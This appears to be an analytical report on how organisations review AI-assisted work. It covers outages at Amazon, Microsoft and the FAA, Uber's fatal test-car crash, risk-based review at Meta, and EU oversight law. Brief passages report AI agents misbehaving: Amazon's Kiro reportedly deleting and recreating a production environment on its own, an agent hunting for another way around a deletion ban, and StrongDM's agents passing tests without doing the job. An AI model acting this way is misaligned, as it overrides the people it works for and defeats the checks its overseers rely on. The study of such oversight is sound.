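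Failures also happen without AI. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's online office services went down worldwide for about a day. The next day, the US Federal Aviation Administration halted all departing flights in the country for more than four hours. Roda explains in *When nobody checks the work* that both outages followed routine changes whose effects the existing safeguards failed to catch or contain, and that neither has been linked to AI.

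In Microsoft's case, an earlier network upgrade had introduced a fault that had no effect until a later change exposed it. A reviewer who read only the later change could easily have found nothing wrong. In the aviation case, while a contractor was replacing old copper lines with fibre, a router due for replacement began flooding the rest of the air traffic control network. The backup communications ran on the same network, so they didn't help.

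Reading each change more closely might not have prevented either outage. An independent backup would have limited the damage to air traffic whatever the cause, and a separate test database would have protected Lemkin's records. Review is one of several safeguards, and it is easy to overrate after an incident because someone can nearly always say that a person should have checked the work.

The aviation outage also came three days after the agency expanded an AI planning tool nationwide. Officials did not connect the two. If the explanation had been less thorough, many people would probably have blamed the tool, and the outage could have been listed as an AI failure.

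Roda uses the outages to argue that capacity to review software changes has to keep pace with AI-assisted development. That may be right, but the outages didn't involve AI, so they can't show that AI makes review more necessary. They are more useful as a baseline. Organisations were letting faulty changes through long before agents wrote any, so when an AI-assisted change causes an outage, a person might have got it wrong too.

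### What the cases can show

In the Deloitte, Sullivan & Cromwell and Replit cases, someone other than the designated checker found the error. Prevented failures leave no record, so any collection of incidents will consist almost entirely of failed or missing checks, even if designated checks usually work.

For the same reason, a list of failures can't show how much review helps. Suppose someone collects 40 failures and finds that 30 came from unreviewed work and 10 from reviewed work. It looks as though review makes failure three times less likely, but the answer depends on how much work of each kind there was:

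| | Unreviewed pieces | Reviewed pieces | Failure rate if unreviewed | Failure rate if reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most work goes unreviewed | 3,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 1% |
| Most work gets reviewed | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3% | 0.33% |

Both rows show the same 40 failures, but review makes no difference in the first and makes failure nine times less likely in the second. Nobody has figures for the middle columns. Organisations don't publish how many AI-assisted reports they send out unread, and most of those reports probably do no noticeable harm.

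Even with those figures, the comparison could mislead, because organisations tend to review the work they consider risky. Reviewed work might then fail more often than unreviewed work, even if every check was worth doing. Anthropic's comparison of its manual and automatic modes had the same weakness.

Blaming an incident on missing review also assumes that a reviewer would have caught the error. This is a safe assumption for the invented book in Deloitte's report, provided the reviewer looked up the references, because a search would have shown that the book didn't exist. It is less safe for the ship, because a second analyst who read only the finished report could not have seen the mistake, and one with access to the manifest might have misread it too.

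The people who explain an incident often have a stake in how it is explained. A law firm would rather say that individuals broke a good rule than that the rule doesn't work, and a supplier of AI tools would rather blame the way a customer used them. Amazon, for example, has disputed press accounts that linked some of its outages to AI-assisted changes. News outlets have an interest too, because a story about AI nearly starting a war attracts more readers than one about an analyst misreading a manifest. These accounts may still be true, but the organisation concerned usually holds the details needed to check them.

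Totals have the same problems as individual cases, but the problems are harder to notice. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms involving AI, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. In *Who's in control of your business?*, Vincze (2026), who runs a firm that sells AI governance services, cites these figures from Stanford University's AI Index as evidence that organisations urgently need to establish who is accountable for AI and whether anyone checks its output.

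Recorded incidents rose 55% from 2024 to 2025. If the amount of work organisations used AI for grew by the same percentage, the number of incidents per piece of work didn't change, and if it grew faster, the rate fell. Journalists may also have become more interested in AI failures, which would raise the count even if the failures themselves hadn't changed. The database also covers many kinds of harm that no reviewer at an ordinary company could have prevented, including deliberate misuse such as faked videos.

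The AI Incident Database also misses a great deal. Charlotin's figures imply about 940 court cases from before 2026, more than the 595 incidents of every kind that the database recorded in 2024 and 2025 together. The court cases have been falling, while the incident total went up. The two collections cover different years and different events, so both trends could be real. But someone could cite the incident total to argue that unchecked AI work is becoming more dangerous, or the court cases to argue that it is becoming less so.

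Individual cases are better evidence about particular safeguards, because one example can refute a claim that something can't happen, even though it doesn't show how often it does. The April 2026 incident at Sullivan & Cromwell showed that invented cases can get through despite compulsory training, a strict manual and a separate citation review. Lemkin's case showed that telling an agent to wait for permission is less reliable than preventing it from acting without permission.

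Cases can also help a firm estimate the loss from an escaped defect, an input that Lijo's model doesn't supply. The firm could start with refunds, fines and the hours spent rereading old filings. But small failures don't make the news, so an estimate based on published incidents will be too high. If the firm in the worked example used headlines to put the loss at 6,000 minutes when it was really 600, it would check each draft for about 24 minutes. The total per draft would then be about 25 minutes, compared with 18 for the best check.

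## What organisations change after an incident

The popular claim usually ends with managers learning from a serious failure to value the people who check the work. Amazon is a useful test of this because it pushed its engineers to use AI, had a run of outages, and then reportedly tightened its checks. But much of what outsiders know comes from leaked documents, and the company disputes newspapers' interpretations of them.

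### The push for AI, and a deleted environment

Amazon engineers told the New York Times that teams had been cut in half but were still expected to produce as much code, according to TechSpot's *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line*. One said that a website feature that used to take a few weeks now often had to be ready in a few days. Amazon launched a coding agent called Kiro in July 2025. Managers set a goal of 80% weekly use and tracked adoption closely, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The company laid off about 30,000 corporate workers between October 2025 and January 2026.

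In December 2025 Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had a disruption that lasted 13 hours, according to the Financial Times. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* summarises the newspaper's account, which came from several anonymous employees. They said Kiro was working autonomously when it ran into a problem and decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

Amazon replied that the cause was a person's mistake in setting access controls. It said the disruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. It also denied the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS.

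The two explanations of the December event are compatible. An agent can delete only what its permissions allow, so the employees may have been describing what Kiro did while the company was explaining why Kiro was able to do it.

Amazon says the event had little impact, but that it then made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. If that is right, a small failure can be enough to make a company strengthen human review. But Amazon said this publicly only in February 2026, after the newspaper's report, so it is hard to tell how much the press attention influenced the decision.

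AWS had a much larger outage in October 2025. Hall (2026), in *AI code quality*, points out that the published cause was a timing fault in older automation, which erased the network address of a database service. People sometimes count this outage as an AI failure, but Hall argues that blaming every outage on a language model hides the mechanism that failed.

### Two outages in four days

On 2 March 2026, Amazon's retail site began showing customers wrong delivery times at checkout. According to internal documents obtained by Business Insider, the incident led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, and Q, Amazon's AI assistant, contributed to it. On 5 March, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for nearly six hours. NDTV's summary of the documents puts lost orders from that outage at 6.3 million. Someone had deployed a change without following the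 formal documentation and approval process.

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports four high-severity incidents in one week. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the retail site's infrastructure, devoted part of a regular operations meeting on 10 March to the outages. According to the Financial Times, a briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that one fault affected many things at once. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but someone deleted that reference before the meeting. Perhaps whoever deleted it wanted to protect the AI programme from embarrassment, or perhaps the first draft was wrong.

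Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In the incident involving the tool, presumably the one on 2 March, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki page. If the documents are right, the 5 March outage, which lost over 50 times as many orders, happened because a human check was skipped. Nothing in the documents connects that outage to AI.

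The 5 March outage is evidence that approval processes protect a company only if people can't go around them. It is weaker evidence of a problem with AI, though commentators have tended to treat the outages as one story about AI. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, for example, concludes that Amazon's trouble came from relying on an immature technology without proper safeguards.

### The rule that may not exist

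The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon would now need a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Amazon has always had code review, but The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* notes that a separate approval for AI-assisted work would be new. Amazon says the report is false, and a spokesperson told Fortune that there was no such requirement (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*).

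Business Insider's documents describe a somewhat different measure, a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 systems that directly affect customers. For each change, engineers had to get reviews from two people, record the change in an approval tool and pass automated reliability checks. Treadwell called this "controlled friction" and promised more durable safeguards later, some based on fixed rules and some on AI agents.

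The reset may explain part of the dispute. As reported, it applied to changes in critical systems whether or not AI had helped write them, so Amazon could have introduced it and still truthfully denied having a special rule for engineers who use AI. But the Financial Times was specific about senior sign-off. Either its report was wrong or Amazon dropped the plan, and outsiders can't tell which.

Suppose the rule had existed all along. It would have been a poor fit for the incidents that prompted it:

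| Incident | Reported cause | Would senior sign-off on AI-assisted changes have helped? | A more direct safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025, cloud service | Access controls allowed too much | Only if the agent had to wait for it | Narrower permissions |
| 2 March, delivery times | Engineer followed advice based on an old wiki page | Perhaps, if the senior engineer knew the page was out of date | Correcting or removing the page |
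| 5 March, six-hour outage | Change skipped an existing approval process | Probably not | Software that blocks unapproved changes |

The reset seems better designed. It covered the systems where a failure would do the most damage, and its automated checks could have stopped a change like the one on 5 March if engineers could not bypass them.

Amazon's divisions may also have learned little from each other. According to Amazon, AWS made peer review mandatory for production access after December, yet in March a change to the retail site still went live without the required approval. The two divisions run different systems, so the retail division may not have been able to adopt AWS's fix easily, but the lesson about controlling access to live systems would have applied to both.

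### Second thoughts about approval

In June 2026 Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, told The Register that having a human in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard". He said that people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions do a good job at first, then an okay job, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them to hospital staff who jump at every alarm on their first day and stop responding after weeks of false ones. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* summarises the interview.

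Brandwine prefers what he calls "accountability end to end". Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, and the logs record which person it acted for. That person answers for the result even if nobody approved the individual steps. Amazon also limits what each agent may do, using fixed bans on destructive actions and permissions generated for the task. Brandwine added that agents behaved much better when told why an action was forbidden. An agent told only that it may not delete a database might look for another way to do it.

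Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, points out that Amazon benefits from this argument because it sells services for running agents, and customers can run far more agents if nobody has to approve each action. Still, Anthropic found much the same decline within a session when it tested approval prompts.

Amazon's demand for more human review in March is compatible with Brandwine's criticism of human review in June, because two engineers examining one change to the checkout system have a very different job from a programmer answering a hundred prompts a day. His criticism applies to the engineers only if they have so many changes to read that their job becomes like the programmer's.

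If the 90 days began with the March meeting, they ended in early June. Amazon does not seem to have published any results. In October it published a memo to its engineers. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) says that AI will be at the centre of software engineering and urges engineers to adopt it as soon as possible. The memo calls measures such as AI usage "deeply flawed" but says they correlate well with the results that matter, which are slow to appear and hard to isolate.

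The memo also invites engineers to report work that AI does not help with, as "a finding, not a failing". *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)* (Neely, 2026) notes that the same memo recommends looking at the lowest tenth of AI adopters to find teams that aren't embracing the tools. An engineer with doubts might reasonably keep quiet. Yet the work still has to be checked. In *From AI-Assisted to AI-Native* (Liguori, 2026), an AWS engineer describes a pilot with 50 teams and explains that faster coding moves the bottleneck towards review.

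Even a published improvement would be hard to interpret. Suppose the retail site normally has one severe incident every two weeks. After a week with four, the next week will have half an incident on average, a fall of nearly 90%, even if managers change nothing. Companies introduce new rules after unusually bad periods, so the rules get credit for improvements that would have happened anyway. Road authorities have the same problem with speed cameras, which they tend to install where there has just been a run of crashes.

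### Uber's second operator

Uber's automated test cars at first carried two employees. One sat behind the wheel, ready to take over, and the other recorded on a laptop what the system was doing. In late 2017 Uber removed the second employee, whose job it regarded as data handling rather than safety. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of the cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. After her death, Uber put a second person back in the cars.

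The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed hard braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay to reduce false alarms and give the operator time to react. The operator was looking down at her phone for most of the last few seconds.

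The Board gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising operators ineffectively and doing too little about complacency. A camera in the car recorded the operator, but supervisors rarely checked whether operators were following the rules. The Board found that removing the second employee had worsened this problem. When Uber returned to public roads in December 2018, it again put two people in each car. It had also removed the one-second delay and installed a system that raised an alert if the operator looked away.

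A second person might well have prevented the crash, if only because it is harder to look at a phone beside a colleague. But when Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt (2000) had people fly a simulated aircraft with an unreliable automated aid, pairs were no better than individuals at avoiding the errors that come from relying on it. Uber also changed several other things at the same time, so its later record isn't enough to tell how much the second operator contributed.

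### How long the lesson lasts

Amazon and Uber both acted after failures, but two cases can't show whether organisations generally become safer. In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) studied orbital rocket launches, where failures are hard to hide. They compared each launch's chance of failure with the organisation's number of earlier successes and failures, giving less weight to older experience. Earlier failures improved later performance more than earlier successes did, and the knowledge gained from failures faded more slowly than the knowledge gained from successes.

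For example, in October 2002 a piece of insulating foam broke off during the launch of the space shuttle Atlantis and hit one of its boosters. The mission went well and NASA kept flying. In January 2003 foam damaged Columbia's wing, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven people on board. NASA grounded the fleet and began a major investigation only after Columbia was lost.

Madsen and Desai's result may not apply fully to office work. A rocket explosion leads to an expensive investigation, while a wrong figure in a report may lead to an apology and a corrected copy. Failures are also most common early in a rocket's development, when engineers have the most faults left to fix, and statistical adjustments may not fully account for this.

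Individuals and organisations may learn differently. KC, Staats and Gino (2013) studied 71 heart surgeons who performed more than 6,500 operations with a new technique over ten years. The surgeons learned more from their own successes than from their own failures, but more from colleagues' failures than from colleagues' successes. One explanation is that people attribute their own failures to bad luck and other people's to mistakes. If reviewers learn the same way, a firm may gain more from showing everyone a missed defect than from sending it back to the person who missed it.

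Organisations can also forget the lesson. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, studied drug makers and argued that a serious error turns a company's attention to safety, but that its attention drifts back to other goals, such as innovation, until the next error. NASA seems to have followed a similar course. It strengthened its safety organisation after losing Challenger in 1986, then cut staff and inspections in the 1990s. The board that investigated the loss of Columbia found that many of the old organisational problems had returned.

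Lijo's formula shows how forgetting could shorten reviews. Suppose the AI errs in 10% of drafts, but after an incident reviewers believe it errs in 30%. They check each draft for 17.8 minutes, when 12.3 would be best. If every quiet year then lowers their estimate by a third, the check gets about two minutes shorter each year. It reaches the best length during the third year, and reviewers stop checking in the ninth, even though the AI still errs in 10% of drafts.

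So forgetting is useful at first, because it corrects an overreaction. But a firm that counts only incidents cannot tell when the forgetting has gone too far, because its third year looks the same as its eighth. By the end of the seventh year the check will take under four minutes, and the firm may still not have had another incident.

### Hindsight

After a failure, people tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Fischhoff (1975) gave participants a description of a war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each possible outcome had been. Those who weren't told the result gave a British victory about a 34% chance on average. Those told that the British had won gave it 57%, although he had asked them to judge from the description alone.

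Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested how hindsight affects judgments about precautions in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*. Some participants had to decide whether a city should pay for protection against a possible flood, and three-quarters decided that a flood was too unlikely to justify it. Others received the same evidence but learned that the flood had happened, and most of them thought the city had been negligent not to pay. A warning about hindsight made no significant difference.

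Uber's decision to remove the second operator looks reckless now, but before the crash that operator's main task was labelling data. The Board's criticism rested on more than hindsight, since research on complacency was decades old and Uber already had the camera footage. Amazon's managers are in a harder position. A senior engineer might have caught the bad advice on 2 March, but managers can't tell from that one case how often such advice leads to an outage, or how many harmless changes the engineer would have to read to catch a harmful one.

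### Who gets the blame

When an automated system fails, its designers and managers have usually shaped the outcome long before the operator could act. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that responsibility still often falls on the nearest person, even one with limited control over the system. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

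Uber's operator is close to this description. Prosecutors charged her, not the company. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Kahn (2019), in Fortune, puts more weight on the people who set the car's tolerances, probably to spare passengers sudden braking and swerves. Elish's idea doesn't fit perfectly, because the operator could have watched the road. But if the company had only replaced her with a more careful driver, it would have kept the one-second delay and the neglected camera.

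Amazon also publicly attributed the December disruption to "user error" and the AI-related incident in March to an engineer who followed bad advice. In the March statement, however, it acknowledged that its systems had let the engineer's mistake spread further than it should have.

Brandwine's system of accountability gives the person who must answer for an agent a good reason to limit its access. But if the agent does something that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, that person will be easy to blame because their name is in the logs. Senior engineers who must sign dozens of changes a day would be in a similar position. The Next Web reports that IBM has warned of "liability laundering" by companies that put a human in the loop.

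Workers themselves may be less likely to blame the person closest to the error. *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (Tilo, 2026) describes a survey of 514 American workers in fields such as manufacturing and construction. They read about a faulty safety procedure, and researchers randomly varied who or what had written it. When an unreviewed AI draft led to a serious injury, 56% blamed company leaders or the safety department, and 9% blamed the employee who had handled the document.

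Only 39% of respondents blamed leaders or the safety department when somebody had reviewed the AI draft. Adding a reviewer may therefore protect managers from blame even if the reviewer misses the error. The survey came from a company that sells safety equipment and recorded opinions about an imaginary case, so it is weak evidence about how real employers behave.

### Learning from other people's failures

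If every firm learned from other firms' incidents, far fewer incidents would be needed to teach them all. Madsen (2009) found some evidence of this kind of learning in American coal mining between 1983 and 2006, where companies learned to prevent disasters from other companies' disasters as well as their own. Yet lawyers have kept filing invented citations despite years of publicity about court penalties.

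Coal mines have a lot in common, and government inspectors investigate their disasters and publish the causes. The Board did the same for Uber, so other companies testing automated cars could read about the delay in braking and the unwatched footage. Amazon's competitors have only leaked extracts and the company's rebuttals, so they can't be sure whether the AI-specific sign-off rule existed or, if it did, whether it worked.

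### Are the new rules worth it?

Wharton recommends senior review for AI-assisted changes that affect revenue, legal compliance or customers. Such review can help because a senior engineer may know things that neither the AI nor a junior colleague does, such as which wiki pages are out of date. The rule also slows changes while a company works out better safeguards. Amazon reportedly admitted in the briefing that best practices for new uses of generative AI were "not yet fully established".

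The main objection is that experienced reviewers are scarce. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* points out that Amazon would be adding work for a greatly reduced staff, and quotes a longstanding employee who called the daily workload "untenable". Tired reviewers would miss more errors and have less time for improvements that prevent them. Holger Mueller, an analyst quoted in Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding*, argues that people should compare the error rate of AI code with that of humans. On that view, a special rule for AI-assisted changes makes sense only if they fail more often or do more harm than other changes.

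A second reviewer may also add less than managers expect. Under Lijo's detection curve, two people who each search at random for six minutes find the same share of defects as one person who searches for twelve. If each checks for half as long because they are relying on the other, they will find no more defects together than one reviewer would have found alone.

Some rough numbers show how much the scope of a rule matters. Suppose each of Amazon's 335 critical systems has ten changes a week, and the reset adds half an hour of review to each change. Over 90 days, that adds about 21,500 hours of review across 43,000 changes, which costs $3.2 million at $150 an hour. If customers later placed half of the 6.3 million lost orders anyway, and each of the others would have earned Amazon $4, the outage cost Amazon about $12.6 million. The reset would pay for itself if it prevented one such outage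 a year.

If the company applied the same rule to ten times as many changes, most of them in systems where a failure does little harm, the cost would rise to $32 million every 90 days with hardly any extra benefit. To cover its cost, the rule would have to prevent about ten such outages a year. These inputs are guesses and leave out the cost of delaying useful changes, but the comparison favours strict review of a few hundred critical systems over a blanket rule for AI-assisted work.

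The reset's 90-day limit was also sensible in principle, because it gave Amazon a date to decide whether the extra review was worth keeping. To decide well, managers would have needed to record what the second reviewers caught that the first had missed. If they counted only outages, they could have read a spring with few outages as a sign either that the reset had worked or that they no longer needed it.

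## How organisations decide how much to review

Amazon reportedly limited its extra reviews to systems where a failure would directly affect customers. Any organisation that produces more AI-assisted work than its people can read needs some rule like this. The rules differ mainly in which sign of risk they use, such as the kind of work, the AI's stated confidence, a statistical score or a record of past performance.

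### Sorting work by the harm a mistake could do

In a tiered system, managers list the kinds of work their staff do with AI. They ask how much harm an error in each could do and how easily someone could undo it, then set a level of review to match. A summary of an internal meeting might go out without review, while a payment instruction might need two people to check it. BCG, a consulting firm, recommends varying review because checking everything can use up all the time the AI saves. It also advises managers to count review time when they decide whether a tool is worth buying, so that nobody later treats it as an unexpected cost to cut.

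*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes Claude Code customers who let auto mode approve most commands but make exceptions. An engineer at the software company Gusto checks each step by hand when the agent touches live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. The article is marketing, but the exceptions make sense because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

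Whether someone can undo a mistake depends partly on preparation. Lemkin recovered his deleted database only because a rollback worked. A firm that has tested its backups can safely put more work in a lower review tier.

Suppose a team has 1,000 AI drafts a week and 60 reviewer hours, which is 3.6 minutes per draft. One draft in ten contains an error, whatever its tier. Reviewers find errors according to Lijo's detection curve, with κ = 5 minutes, and the authors make the repairs. The team could divide its time like this:

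| Tier | Drafts | Loss per missed error | Check per draft | Reviewer hours | Errors missed | Total later loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, hard to undo | 100 | 100 hours | 18 minutes | 30 | 0.3 | 27 hours |
| Moderate | 300 | 10 hours | 6 minutes | 30 | 9 | 90 hours |
| Minor, easy to undo | 600 | 30 minutes | None | 0 | 60 | 30 hours |

The team misses about 69 errors a week and loses about 148 hours. If it spent 3.6 minutes on every draft instead, it would miss only 49 errors, but nearly five of those would be severe, so it would lose about 647 hours. A manager who looked only at the number of missed errors would choose the second policy, even though it loses more hours.

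With unlimited reviewers, the team would ideally spend about 24 minutes on each severe draft and 12 on each moderate one, for a total of 102 hours a week. It has only 60 hours, so under this detection curve it should shorten every check by about six minutes rather than stop checking moderate drafts. Spending all 60 hours on severe drafts would raise the loss to 331 hours.

Sorting is the weak point. If the team misfiles ten severe drafts a week as minor, it misses one more severe error on average, and the weekly loss rises from 148 hours to about 245. Authors in a hurry have a reason to misfile, since a lower tier means a faster release. A draft can also come to belong in a higher tier without anyone noticing, for example when a director uses an unreviewed meeting summary to approve a purchase.

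### Asking the AI how confident it is

Under a tiered system, every draft of the same kind gets the same level of review. To distinguish between these drafts, BCG suggests, as one option, asking the AI to rate its confidence in each answer and sending the low-confidence answers to a person.

This works only if confidence is lower when the answer is wrong. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong et al., 2024) found that language models mostly rated their confidence between 80% and 100% and were usually overconfident. Newer models may do better. But some errors give a model no reason to lower its rating, such as a fact it copied correctly from an outdated page. Amazon's AI tool reportedly gave bad advice in March for this reason.

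Even a useful rating may not justify skipping the drafts a model is confident about. Suppose the model marks 200 of 1,000 drafts as doubtful, and these contain 60 of the 100 errors. The other 800 still have an error rate of 5%, well above the 0.85% threshold in Lijo's base example. The best check would take about 18 minutes for each doubtful draft and 9 for each of the others, so the rating is more useful for deciding how long to check a draft than whether to check it.

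### Scoring the risk of code changes

Software companies have a richer record because they can often trace a failure to the change that caused it. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes an unnamed large technology company that used to ban all code changes during major revenue periods such as the holiday season. The bans reduced outages but slowed developers, so the company moved towards judging the risk of changes.

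Meta has published the most detailed account of such a system. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that over a year the average change written or submitted by a person doubled in length, while the number of changes per developer rose 51%. Together these increases imply roughly three times as much code per developer. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

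Meta's answer, RADAR, lets some changes go in without human review. Many of the AI-written ones come from runbooks, which are saved instructions for one kind of task, such as deleting unused code. A change from an eligible runbook has to pass three checks:

1. Fixed rules exclude sensitive code, including code that falls under financial reporting law.
2. A statistical model estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident, and the score must fall below a set limit.
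3. An AI reviewer reads the change. It must place every part in a safe category, such as formatting or added tests, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.

The change then waits for a set period in which a person can still reject it. If it fails any check, it goes to a human reviewer. The least risky half of changes from runbooks with good records can pass the second check, compared with only the least risky 5% of changes that people write, by default. The limit is looser for runbooks because each one repeats a narrow task, while a person might be changing anything.

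RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Developers reversed RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and the RADAR-reviewed changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth of the rate. These figures are weak evidence that dropping human review was safe, because Meta selected the changes for being low-risk. Adams and colleagues give an example in which flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents and misses the other 40%. The flagged changes would be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as the rest, so a good risk score can produce a large gap in incident rates even if the other checks catch nothing.

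A footnote in the paper is more relevant to deciding how much to review. Experts went through the incidents and apparently judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. Their judgment is more persuasive because hindsight usually leads people to overestimate what a reviewer would have caught. But the experts knew which system they were assessing, and the paper doesn't give the number of incidents.

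Better evidence that risk scores can direct human attention comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women either to this system or to one in which an AI scored each scan for risk, two radiologists read the riskiest scans, and one read the rest. The AI system cut the number of readings by 44% and found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0 under the normal system (Hernström et al., 2025). A 2026 follow-up in *The Lancet* counted cancers that appeared between screenings, which are roughly equivalent to escaped defects. The rate was 1.55 per thousand women with the AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Using one radiologist instead of two for lower-risk scans therefore did no detectable harm, but the AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists,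 so the results can't be attributed to the routing alone.

### Checking a random sample

Reviewers who read only the work a rule selects learn nothing about the errors the rule misses. Reviewing a random sample of the rest corrects this. In the tiering example, reviewers could pick 20 of the 600 minor drafts each week. If ten of each week's 600 are severe drafts misfiled as minor, reviewers have a 29% chance of seeing at least one in a week and a 74% chance over four weeks. They can recognise a misfiled draft at a glance, so checking the sample takes little time.

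A firm can learn from a sample that its review rule is bad, but sampling does much less to protect the people an error harms. If one draft in a thousand contains a ruinous error and reviewers read 5% of the drafts, about 19 in 20 of the flawed drafts go out unread. A team producing 1,000 drafts a week would find one roughly every 20 weeks. The firm therefore still needs to check every draft in the severe tier.

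### Reviewing less as a record grows

Meta decides which runbooks can skip human review partly by their records. Over the previous 60 days, a runbook must have caused no production incidents, and people must rarely have rejected or reversed its changes. It must also have produced a minimum number of changes. If two runbooks make identical changes but only one has a history of reversals, Meta's RADAR system will block only that one.

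The minimum number matters because, by the rule Lijo uses for audits, a runbook with no incidents in 600 changes could still cause one in every 200. A runbook that makes ten changes a day needs the full 60 days to reach 600. One that makes 2,000 a day makes 120,000 in that time, and if none of them causes an incident, its rate by the same rule is no worse than about one in 40,000.

A record is also only as reliable as the reviewers who made it. A low rejection rate is one of Meta's conditions, but tired reviewers also reject few changes. As with Lijo's audits, a new model or a new kind of work needs a new record. Jarmak advises extending an agent's authority one kind of action at a time, without treating success at one kind as evidence about another, and keeping some approvals permanently.

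Individuals reduce their checking less systematically. Anthropic (2025) quotes an engineer who compared Claude Code to Google Maps, which the engineer first used only on unfamiliar routes and now uses for the daily commute. Relying on a tool more is sensible if it keeps proving right, but this is harder to judge in programming than in driving, because a security fault may go unnoticed for years, whereas a driver soon notices a wrong turning.

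### Replacing people with automated checks

Some checks don't need a person. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, ban the most dangerous commands so that no reviewer has to recognise them. Before auto mode existed, one of the engineers built a tool similar to it, in which a small AI model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person.

An AI reviewer doesn't get bored, and Anthropic's automated check stopped far more planted commands than its testers did. But an AI reviewer may overlook the same kinds of errors as the AI that did the work. Two checks that each catch 80% of errors will together miss 4% if their misses are unrelated, and 20% if they miss the same ones. A firm that replaces a person with a second copy of the drafting model may miss closer to 20%.

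StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to computer systems, has gone further than Meta. Its three-person AI team does not allow people to write or review code. In *Software Factories and the Agentic Moment* (2026), StrongDM's co-founder Justin McCarthy explains that from late 2024 the team saw long AI coding sessions begin to accumulate correct work instead of errors. The team therefore judges a program by what it does rather than by how its code reads.

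Agents found ways to pass ordinary tests without doing the job, so the team now writes scenarios describing what a user should be able to do and stores them where the coding agents can't see them. It also built imitations of services such as Slack and Jira, so that it can run thousands of scenarios an hour without touching the real services.

This is still human review in a sense, since people decide what the software must do and how to test it. But scenarios only cover situations somebody thought of. An access-control program can pass every scenario and still let in an intruder who does something unexpected, which an experienced reader of the code might have foreseen. McCarthy's account doesn't compare the team's defects with those of a team that reads its code, so the case shows that a serious company will work this way, but not how well the approach works.

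### How AI laboratories review their own code

Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. They used Claude for about 60% of their work, but more than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. They preferred to delegate tasks that were easy to check or where quality mattered little. A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", like one from a talented but inexperienced colleague.

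By March 2026 Anthropic reported that code output per engineer had tripled in a year and that human review had become a bottleneck. It assigned a team of AI reviewers to nearly every change, though a person still had to approve each change. The share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as wrong. Anthropic published these figures to launch the reviewer as a product, and they measure comments rather than prevented failures. Still, the earlier 16% suggests that human reviewers had been skimming many changes.

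A team at OpenAI stopped requiring human approval for changes to its code. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how the team built a product of about a million lines in five months without writing any by hand. People could review changes but didn't have to, and agents did almost all of the reviewing. Lopopolo writes that the team chose this policy because agents produced changes so fast that fixing a mistake took less time than waiting for approval. He adds that the same policy would be irresponsible in a team that produces few changes. The product had only internal users and some outside testers, so its mistakes were also easier to undo than mistakes in ChatGPT would be.

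Google described a more conventional arrangement in February 2026, when its finance chief told investors that coding agents wrote about half of the company's code and engineers then reviewed it. That review could be anything from reading the code closely to approving it without reading it. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI don't say how long their staff spend reviewing each change.

### What the law asks for

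Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and the setting where it is used. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

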